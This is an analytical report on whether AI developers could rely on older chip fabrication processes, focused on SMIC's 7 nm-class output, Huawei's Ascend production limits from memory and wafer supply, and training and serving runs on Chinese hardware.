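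These ratios have little bearing on the fabs AI companies would fall back on. Khan counted every process at 16 nm or below as state of the art, so his factor of ten compares that whole group with older technology, not 7 nm with 3 nm.

A chip made on an old process can still have a modern design. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which TSMC made on 16 nm. Most of that gain came from design improvements, and a chip designed today for 16 nm could include many of them.

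Current prices change the comparison considerably. Suppose a 3 nm GPU costs $40,000, draws 1,000 watts and stays in use for four years. The data centre uses twice the chip's power, electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the building costs $10,000 per kilowatt and lasts 15 years. A 7 nm version with the same performance would need about 2.9 times the silicon and twice the power. The table assumes wafer prices of $20,000 for 3 nm and $10,000 for 7 nm, with equal yields.

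| Cost over four years | 3 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | $1,400 | $2,000 |
| Memory, packaging and the seller's margin | $38,600 | $38,600 |
| Electricity | $5,600 | $11,400 |
| Share of the building | $5,300 | $10,900 |
| Total | $50,900 | $62,900 |

The 7 nm version costs about 24% more, a much smaller penalty than the 2020 results might suggest. In Khan and Mann's model, the silicon cost a few hundred dollars, so electricity could easily cost more. Today's buyers pay mainly for memory and Nvidia's profit, which don't depend on the process. This estimate leaves out the extra packaging needed to join six large dies instead of two, which could cost more than the silicon. It also leaves out chip design costs.

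Even the saving on silicon may not continue at the leading edge. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* finds that the cost per transistor had been nearly flat for years and began to rise with 2 nm and A16. If a 2 nm wafer costs $30,000 and holds 1.2 times as many transistors as a $20,000 3 nm wafer, each transistor costs 25% more. AI companies would then be paying more per transistor to get lower power use and more computing in each package.

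AI companies have good reason to pay for newer chips. With a fixed supply of electricity, a company could run only half as much computing on 7 nm chips as on 3 nm ones, whatever the chips cost. It would also need 2.9 times as many wafers for the same output, which matters most when wafers are scarce. However, as of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, according to IFP, an American think tank. AI companies can evidently do frontier work a generation or more behind the newest process, as long as they can get enough chips and power.

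## What Chinese fabs can produce without the newest machines

China is the only country trying to supply frontier AI developers from older fabs on a large scale. Its main foundry, SMIC, works under export controls that a fab in Texas or Ireland wouldn't face, so SMIC's results are probably a lower bound on what an older process can do for AI.

### How SMIC reached 7 nm with DUV

In 2019 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. China kept buying DUV machines and imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024. Later rules blocked many of the better models and limited which Chinese fabs could receive them.

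Those rules have had gaps. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Japan and the Netherlands often matched American controls six months late or never, which gave Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment. It also says some SMIC sites can still buy ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine good enough for 7 nm chips. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, attributes China's 7 nm chips to stockpiled ASML machines rather than Chinese inventions.

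SMIC took only two years to move from 14 nm to 7 nm chips, which it was shipping by 2022 (South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC achieves 7-nm tech breakthrough*). It calls its 7 nm process N+1. Chips made with N+2 appeared in Huawei's phones in 2023, and N+3 was used for the Kirin 9030 phone processor in late 2025.

For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Kirin 9030 and measured it. In its lowest layer of wiring, the wires repeat every 32.5 nm. A single DUV exposure can print wires that repeat about every 72 nm at best. Doubling the pattern reduces that to 36 nm, which is still too coarse, so SMIC has to double it twice. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, need only one doubling. TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, uses only single doubling throughout its wiring.

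The 32.5 nm wires are closer together than the 36 nm wires in Intel's newest 18A processors, but Ahmad and Wagner themselves call that comparison "cherry picked." 18A has its power wires on the back of the wafer, so it doesn't need such tight spacing on the front.

### Is N+3 a 7 nm or a 5 nm process?

SMIC doesn't give N+3 a nanometre label, and others disagree about which label fits. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relayed industry claims that SMIC was about to finish a 5 nm process. SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng says Chinese processors now perform at 7 nm and 5 nm levels, according to *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026). Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7 nm process in one passage and puts it in a "5–7 nm" class in another.

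The measurements suggest that SMIC's N+3 is a 7 nm-class process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled version of SMIC's earlier 7 nm technology, significantly less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. The densities below are from Ahmad and Wagner, except for the last, which is from Epoch AI.

| Process | Millions of transistors per mm² |
|---|---|
| TSMC N6 (improved 7 nm) | 107.7 |
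| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4 (estimated), about equal to TSMC's 5 nm | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5 (estimated) | 163.6 |
| TSMC N3P (3 nm, used for Rubin) | 224 |

N+3 is 5% denser than TSMC's improved 7 nm process and about 18% less dense than its 5 nm process.

The Kirin 9030 does worse on energy efficiency. The main core of Apple's M1, a laptop chip TSMC made on 5 nm in 2020, does 57% more integer work than the Kirin's best core at a similar 4.5 watts. TSMC claims that moving from its 7 nm process to 5 nm increases speed by only 15% at equal power, so most of the gap must come from Apple's better core design or from weaknesses in SMIC's transistors. This comparison can't separate the two.

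Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC's N+4 process to need double doubling on more layers, and N+5 to need power wiring on the back of the wafer. They think each change is plausible alone, but that the two together will take longer and cost more than the step to N+3.

### Yield and the smaller dies of the Ascend 950

SMIC doesn't publish yields, and outside estimates are limited. Morgan Stanley expected 30% of SMIC's AI dies to work by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. TrendForce's report put the yield of SMIC's 5 nm-class wafers at a third of TSMC's and their cost at up to 50% more. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, a 70% yield for Huawei's phone processor dies, at 137 square millimetres each.

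The yield formula converts these yields into defect rates. If Morgan Stanley's 30% was for the 665-square-millimetre dies of Huawei's Ascend 910C, SMIC had about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI's assumption implies about 0.26. The table applies both rates to the 910C and to the Ascend 950, whose two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. It counts only whole dies and assumes that no chips fail in packaging.

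| Assumed defects per cm² | Yield of a 910C die | 910C chips per wafer | Yield of a 950 die | 950 chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 30% | 12 | 49% | 35 |
| 0.26 | 18% | 7 | 35% | 25 |

With the smaller dies, SMIC gets about three times as many chips from each wafer, partly because a 950 contains 40% less silicon than a 910C. The area of working silicon per wafer also rises to 1.7 times its previous level at the lower defect rate and 2.1 times at the higher one, so the change makes sense even for a buyer who cares only about total computing power.

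Huawei could use large dies in the 910C because it didn't depend on SMIC to make them. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through a shell company.

### How long a wafer takes, and how many SMIC can make

JP Morgan's analysts estimate that SMIC takes six months to process a wafer of Ascend dies and that packaging takes another two. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* compares this eight-month total with about three months at TSMC, but the TSMC figure seems to leave out packaging. Shilov (2025), in *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, gives 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm wafer at TSMC and 30 to 60 days for packaging, a total of four to five months.

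The longer wait slows improvement, because SMIC's engineers may not see the effect of changing an early step for almost half a year. It doesn't lower output by itself, because a fab starts new wafers while it works on older ones.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary much more.

| Source | What it counts | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
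| Tom's Hardware | SMIC's target for 7 nm and 5 nm | 100,000, a fivefold rise over two years |
| Morgan Stanley | SMIC's wafers for AI chips, 2025 | 7,000 |
| JP Morgan | 800,000–850,000 large dies for Huawei, 2026 | about 3,000 at a 30% yield |

A fivefold rise to 100,000 implies a starting point of 20,000, less than half of what Patel and colleagues estimated for the end of 2025. The bank figures cover only AI chips, so they don't contradict either number. SMIC also makes phone processors, and at a 70% yield, 30 million of them would take about 7,800 wafers a month.

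SMIC's utilization and revenue figures don't show what its most advanced fabs can produce, because they cover all its fabs, most of which run much older processes. SMIC ran at 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices, as James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). The "AI-related" demand that its co-chief executive described was for controllers, specialty memory and similar parts.

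Capacity outside SMIC could also grow. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to a rival, Hua Hong. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns several new fabs that could together outproduce SMIC. So far, little public evidence shows that any of these plants makes AI dies in volume.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI bases its estimate of Huawei's output on the supply of memory, because it thinks Huawei can get more working dies than it can get memory for. It divides the year's production among three chips according to the memory each can use.

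| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Memory and bandwidth | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | 750,000 | probably LPDDR from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | about 0.8 | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB, 4 TB/s | 320,000 | 240,000 with Chinese HBM, 80,000 with smuggled HBM |

Huawei's 950PR is for prefill, which involves less memory traffic than decode, so it can use LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produces LPDDR in quantity. The 950DT, which is for decode and training, has the same computing dies but uses HBM, which is scarce.

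The number of 910Cs Huawei can make depends on its stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced export controls on HBM in early December 2024 and required full compliance at the end of the month. Patel and colleagues count 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to China between those dates, and a total of 13 million from all suppliers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the total and that each stack held 16 gigabytes, which gives about 166 million gigabytes. It estimates that the chips Huawei made up to the end of 2025 would have used about 122 million gigabytes, including waste in packaging. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses. Using HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

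These parts add up to 1.5 million chips. Converting them gives

1.07 million × 0.5 + 0.43 million × 0.8 ≈ 0.88 million H100-equivalents

Nvidia makes about 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei produces a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so its total computing power is 3.8% of Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's most favourable case for Huawei, the share is 6%.

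Epoch AI compares the 910C, which lacks 8-bit support, with the H100 at 16-bit speeds, and this choice helps Huawei. If the comparison used the H100's 8-bit speed, the 910C would count as only 0.4 of an H100, and Huawei's total would fall to about 0.7 million, or 3% of Nvidia's.

The illegal inputs are the least certain. Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggling partly from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls its estimate highly speculative. The total is more certain because it matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. Huawei's revenue forecast is harder to reconcile with that total. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or $8,000 for each of 1.5 million units, while Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. The other two chips may be much cheaper, or many of the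 units may not bring in revenue until 2027.

### Memory is the limit now, and chip performance later

The stockpile should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make using only HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC. The model uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes a five-month lag from wafer to finished chip, so memory that CXMT starts making in August 2026 doesn't go into a finished Ascend chip until 2027.

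On Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 0.12 million H100-equivalents in 2026, nearly 200 times less than Nvidia. Epoch AI splits that gap into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

| | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

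Memory accounts for most of the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's in 2026. By 2028 CXMT should be making far more HBM, but Nvidia will get much more computing out of each gigabyte. Huawei's output would rise to about 1 million H100-equivalents but still be around 1% of Nvidia's.

The second factor is growing partly because Nvidia is short of HBM too. Its Rubin Ultra was supposed to carry a terabyte of memory, but Epoch AI now assumes 256 gigabytes for 2028. Putting less memory on each chip raises computing power per gigabyte even if the silicon doesn't improve. Huawei could do the same, but it would then need more computing dies for each stack of HBM, and SMIC's wafer supply could become the limit.

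Huawei also has few ways to improve the chips themselves. It plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. The 960 stays on N+3. The 970 will probably use N+4, which should be only about 20% denser. The remaining factor of about 3.3 in the fourfold gain would have to come from more or larger dies in each package, or from better design. Even then, the 970 would only approach the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, four years after that chip came out.

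More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei but would not close its gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese companies start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is up to about three-quarters of what Nvidia is producing in 2026, but Nvidia should pass 90 million by 2028.

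Huawei compares better with Nvidia when output is measured by memory bandwidth. Its output with Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, so it is less far behind in the decode stage of inference than in training.

### Why SemiAnalysis saw room for millions more

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck. They thought 20,000 wafers a month would be plenty for Huawei, and that with enough HBM it could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

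The arithmetic supports the first claim. At 0.18 defects per square centimetre, 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 2.9 million 910Cs a year. The 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate need only 5,500 to 8,500 wafers a month, depending on the defect rate and not counting packaging losses. But making five million 910Cs a year would take about 35,000 wafers a month. That is more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity on SemiAnalysis's estimate, and far more than SMIC could process if the true figure is nearer 20,000.

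The forecast was high for dies, though, but not for finished chips. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, and thought Huawei wouldn't reach a million without more foreign memory. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to that. Epoch AI's total is higher than theirs mainly because Huawei used LPDDR in half of its 2026 chips. Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. The stockpile also lasted longer than they expected.

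This weakens the claim that HBM alone determines how many chips Huawei makes. Another 750,000 950PRs would need no HBM and, at the higher defect rate, about 2,500 more wafers a month. Tom's Hardware reports that customers want more than Huawei can supply. If Huawei still can't make the extra chips, something other than HBM must be short, most likely SMIC's wafers.

### Fifteen designers and one foundry

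Other Chinese companies report a shortage of wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. The shortage is easier to explain if SMIC can make 20,000 advanced wafers a month than if it can make 60,000. Huawei's AI and phone chips could take around 13,000 to 16,000 a month, which would leave little of the lower figure for anyone else.

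Cambricon is the most important of the others. It aims to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its larger Siyuan 590 and 690, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. JP Morgan's forecast of 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC is close to that 300,000. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are also making more of their own chips. Shilov notes that some smaller designers can still use TSMC, but only for simpler 16 nm chips with up to 30 billion transistors, about a seventh as many as Blackwell has.

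Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI chip output, measured in computing power. Including the other Chinese companies would bring the country's 2026 total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 5% of Nvidia's. These companies compete for the same HBM and wafers, so growth at one partly limits growth at the others.

### Stacked logic

Huawei plans to get past SMIC's density limit with LogicFolding, its method of stacking circuits, and will use it in phones first. For the 2026 Kirin, Huawei reports 54% more density, 41% less power and a 13% faster clock. It measured the power saving at a lower speed and voltage and the faster clock at full voltage, so the chip does not achieve both at once.

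Phones are a sensible place to start stacking dies because a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and that heat is much harder to remove from a stack. Smaller dies also have higher yields. At the defect rate where 70% of Kirin dies work, about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. If Huawei bonded untested dies in pairs, both dies would work in about half of the Kirin stacks and in 1% to 2% of the large ones.

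Huawei could avoid most of that loss by testing dies and bonding only the good ones, and machines for this already exist. Smaller dies would also help. If both dies were the size of the 950's, about 12% of untested pairs would work. Export controls largely leave out bonding machines, so Chinese companies can still buy most of them, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way for flash memory. Epoch AI expects the controls to matter more when Huawei tries to improve yields and add a third layer.

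Huawei's roadmap shows transistor density rising slowly from 238 million per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then jumping to 400 million in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner, who count transistors more conservatively, put the 2031 figure at 295 million. They suggest the jump would require a third layer, some use of EUV or much denser DUV printing. AMD's stacked MI450X, counted in the same way, would already have about 460 million in 2026.

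### Chinese lithography in late 2026

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. The prototype produces 15 watts, while the sources in ASML's current machines produce around 500. Exposure time depends on how much light reaches the wafer, so a machine with the Chinese source would need more than 30 times as long for each exposure. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production.

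Besides a light source, an EUV machine needs extremely smooth mirrors and a stage that positions the wafer to within a nanometre or so. According to Tom's Hardware, a laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly completed a prototype of a whole machine. The prototype had made no chips by August, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Chipmakers began volume production with EUV around 2019, about 13 years after ASML delivered its first demonstration machines in 2006. China's engineers may need less time because they know that the method works and can study ASML's solutions. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to matter before 2030, and Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is similarly cautious about the recent announcements.

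China also makes few DUV machines of its own, about five a year against ASML's 130, according to James. The best Chinese model, made by Yuliangsheng, is comparable to a machine that ASML designed in 2008 for 32 nm chips. CSET found that Chinese toolmakers did much better in etching and thin-film deposition from 2019 to 2024. Multipatterning requires a lot of both, so SMIC can buy more of its equipment at home than China's low output of lithography machines would suggest. But for the exposures themselves, SMIC will depend for years on machines that ASML has already delivered and on any models the Netherlands still allows it to buy.

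## Can many weaker chips train and run frontier models?

However many dies SMIC can make, a finished Ascend does much less work than an Nvidia chip, so a developer needs more of them. Epoch AI gives a theoretical peak of 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second (13.5 petaflops, or PFLOPS) for Nvidia's B300, the strongest Blackwell chip, and 2 PFLOPS for Huawei's Ascend 950. On paper, matching 100,000 B300s takes

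100,000 × 13.5 ÷ 2 = 675,000 Ascend 950s

Blackwell's lead over weaker chips depends on the workload. The lead is smaller at 8 or 16 bits, which developers usually use for training, than at 4 bits, which they use mainly for inference. It is smaller still when memory limits performance.

| What has to match | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Ascends needed to match 100,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 675,000 |
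| 8-bit arithmetic | about 5 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | about 500,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 200,000 |

Huawei has announced a cluster of roughly this size. According to Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster connects more than 520,000 Ascend 950DTs in over 10,000 racks. Its peak 8-bit performance would slightly exceed that of 100,000 B300s. But Huawei will probably make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and at that rate one SuperCluster would take about 20 months of production.

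The 675,000 Ascend 950DTs would also need about 1.2 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in its directory of data centres, projects that a new building will add 135 megawatts for about 76,000 of these chips, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network. Tom's Hardware puts an Nvidia rack of 72 slightly older Blackwell GPUs at 145 kilowatts, or 2 kilowatts per GPU, so 100,000 of them need about 200 megawatts, a sixth of what the Ascends would use. The Ascends would also need more power than the largest AI data centre had in November 2026, which was 1,037 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

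### Nvidia's rack and Huawei's pods

A cluster of weak chips also needs a better network, because more data has to move between chips. Nvidia links the 72 GPUs in a rack with a non-blocking network, which means they can all send data at 900 gigabytes per second at the same time, whichever GPU they send it to. Outside the rack, each GPU gets only 100 gigabytes per second.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 extends the fast network to 384 Ascend 910Cs. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 16 racks, 12 for the chips and 4 for switches. The network is also non-blocking, and bandwidth between servers is within 3% of bandwidth inside one. Each chip gets about 400 gigabytes per second, less than half of what Nvidia provides, but a 910C has only about a third of a Blackwell GPU's 16-bit performance. Huawei therefore provides slightly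 more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than Nvidia.

SemiAnalysis found that the CloudMatrix, with five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, has almost twice the 16-bit performance. It draws 559 kilowatts, and Nvidia's rack does about 2.3 times as much work per watt. The CloudMatrix also needs 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. These modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back, use more power and fail more often than the copper cables inside Nvidia's rack.

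Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links 8,192 chips. That is too many for a non-blocking network, so Huawei uses a hierarchy with 64 chips per rack, 16 racks per group of 1,024 chips and eight groups per pod. Each chip can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, but data for a distant chip must pass through several layers of shared links.

Suppose each chip sends data evenly to all the others. Seven-eighths of the traffic then leaves its group of 1,024. If the top layer could carry only a quarter of what the chips can send (an illustrative figure, since Huawei hasn't published the real one), each chip would be limited to

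0.25 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 29% of its full rate

That is still nearly three times what an Nvidia GPU gets outside its rack. But 72 B300s have as much 4-bit performance as 486 Ascend 950s, so an Nvidia customer can keep much more work inside the fast part of the network. Huawei's customers have to arrange their programs so that chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours.

Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, it had roughly one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 hours of GPU time. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, and one on 675,000 chips every four or five minutes. A developer would need software that replaces failed chips without restarting the whole job.

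Huawei's next chip may reduce the number needed to match Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei showed a faster roadmap in September 2026. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gives the following 15,488-chip system a peak of 120,000 PFLOPS, twice the 4-bit figure in the earlier plan. If the new figure is also for 4-bit numbers, each chip would reach 7.7 PFLOPS, and about 174,000 would match 100,000 B300s. By then, Nvidia's customers will have moved on to Rubin, which has 35 PFLOPS per chip.

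### Why communication slows training

In training, each chip processes part of the data and calculates corrections to the model's weights. The chips have to combine their corrections before the next step can begin, so one slow link delays every chip.

A frontier model is also too big for one chip, so developers split it up. One method gives successive layers to different groups of chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line. The later stations have nothing to do when a step begins, and the earlier ones run out of work before it ends. The time lost is

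idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (batches + stages − 1)

Huawei trained its Pangu Ultra MoE model by splitting it into 16 stages, each run by a different group of chips. The chips were reportedly idle 19% of the time, which implies 64 small batches per step, since 15 ÷ (64 + 15) ≈ 0.19. Giving each group two shorter stretches of the model instead of one long one cut the idle share to 15 ÷ (128 + 15), or 10.5%. With 32 stages and otherwise the same setup, it would rise above 19% again. Weaker chips with less memory tend to need more stages, so they spend more of their time idle.

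Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Each token has to be sent to the chips that hold the right experts, and the results then have to be collected. If too many tokens go to the same expert, its chip becomes a bottleneck. Huawei's engineers moved experts between chips during training to even out the load, which raised utilisation by about a tenth.

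### Training runs on Chinese chips

Developers have reported several attempts to train large models on Chinese chips.

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, 2025) | 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascends | completed, 30% utilisation |
| DeepSeek R2 (2025) | not public | Ascends, number not public | reportedly failed |
| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | – | Ascends for part of the work | released, share of training unknown |
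| Meituan's model (2026) | 1 trillion | 50,000 Chinese chips | completed, by Meituan's account |

Pangu is the best-documented example. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, reports that utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into useful work, rose from 18.9% on 4,000 chips to 30.0% on 6,000. The improvement came from software, and the largest part came from reducing the time that Ascend chips spent waiting for instructions from the servers' ordinary processors. Huawei rated the finished model as comparable to DeepSeek R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025.

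A utilisation of 30% looks good next to the 21% that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives for a training run on B300s. But Huawei probably counted more of the work as useful. A common estimate of training work is six operations for each active parameter and token. Pangu uses 39 billion parameters per token and processed 1.46 million tokens per second, so each Ascend did

6 × 39 billion × 1.46 million ÷ 6,000 ≈ 57 trillion useful operations per second

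The Beam team used the same estimate, and its 21% utilisation works out to about 470 trillion operations per second for each B300. One B300 therefore did as much training as eight Ascends, and about 720 B300s could have replaced Huawei's 6,000 Ascends. The Ascends were apparently 910Bs, each roughly half of a 910C. Their utilisation would be about 15% if counted in the same way as Beam's.

Even so, 6,000 of these chips could process 10 trillion tokens in 79 days. So older chips can train a large and capable model, though a 2026 frontier developer would want much more computing than that.

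DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 went worse. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. One likely reason for the difference is that Huawei designed Pangu around its Ascend chips, simulating about 10,000 versions of the model and choosing one that suited them. DeepSeek was moving its own work onto Huawei's software, and Epoch AI describes software for Chinese chips as typically unstable, buggy and poorly documented.

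The evidence for 2026 is thinner. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April and said it had optimised the model for Ascend. Reuters later reported that Ascends had done some of the training, but Cunningham writes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that it is unclear which part. This matters because a developer can do the long first stage on Nvidia chips and use Ascends for a much smaller final stage. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips. This is plausible because Meituan had about eight times as many chips as were used to train Pangu, for a model only 40% larger. But we can't infer from a completed run how long it took or how good the model is. Cunningham still treats training a frontier model entirely on Chinese hardware as an open question.

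### Serving is easier

Inference suits weaker chips better than training does, because separate copies of a model don't have to wait for one another. A chip does about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it reads from memory. In prefill, it can use each weight for every token in the prompt before reading the next weight. In decode, it can use each weight for only one token per user, so it does little arithmetic unless it serves many users together.

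The number of users a chip needs depends on how fast it computes relative to how fast it reads memory. With 8-bit weights, a B300 can do about 625 operations in the time it takes to read one weight, so it needs more than 300 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. The Ascend 950DT is a weaker chip but needs only 125 tokens, so it leaves less of its arithmetic capacity idle during decode. The 950PR has slower memory and needs over 300, but during prefill a prompt of several thousand tokens is more than enough.

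Splitting a model into experts makes it harder to gather enough tokens. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts in most layers and sends each token to eight of them, so each expert receives only one token in 32 on average. Giving each expert 125 tokens takes about 4,000 users at once, far more than one chip has memory for. A large, fast network helps because it lets hundreds of chips divide up the experts and pool their users. In Huawei's test, each computing die held a single expert.

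Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow, served the 671-billion-parameter R1 on a CloudMatrix 384. Each Ascend 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second in decode, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 per chip on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. Similar speeds would be expected from the chips' memory bandwidth, since the 910C reads 3.2 terabytes per second and the H100 3.35. The comparison favours Huawei, though, because its figure comes from a controlled test, while DeepSeek's is an average from daily use.

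When the test required faster answers, with a token every 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second because each chip could serve only about eight users at once instead of 97.

In prefill, each Ascend 910C processed 6,688 tokens per second. Zuo and colleagues' efficiency figures imply that the chip's peak is about 1,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit whole numbers, three-quarters of the H100's 8-bit peak. The 910C doesn't support 8-bit floating-point numbers, but this therefore matters less for inference than for training, at least for models that keep their accuracy with whole numbers, as R1 did on 16 benchmarks.

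These results took a lot of tuning. DeepSeek's researchers had earlier found that a 910C delivered 60% of an H100's inference performance and expected hand-written software to improve on that, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*.

Chinese chips now seem able to serve a good part of their home market. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the *Global Times*, says a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI cards in Zhengzhou could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for tokens. If so, one to two million such cards, about as many chips as Huawei makes in a year, could meet all of it. The estimate comes from state media and would soon be out of date if demand kept growing.

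### Who made the dies

Most of these tests used chips from the 910 series, so they may be weak evidence of what Chinese fabs can do. By March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, which have two dies each, and 600,000 of its 910Bs, which have one, for a total of about 2.4 million dies. SMIC made some of them, but Huawei got over 2.9 million dies from TSMC, which would have been enough for every chip sold. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory.

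The tests are still good evidence about older processes, because the dies are 7 nm-class whichever company made them, but they are weaker evidence that China can train frontier models by itself. Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026, so the Ascend 950 will be a better test of SMIC.

### Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated the campus's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips probably filled each building.

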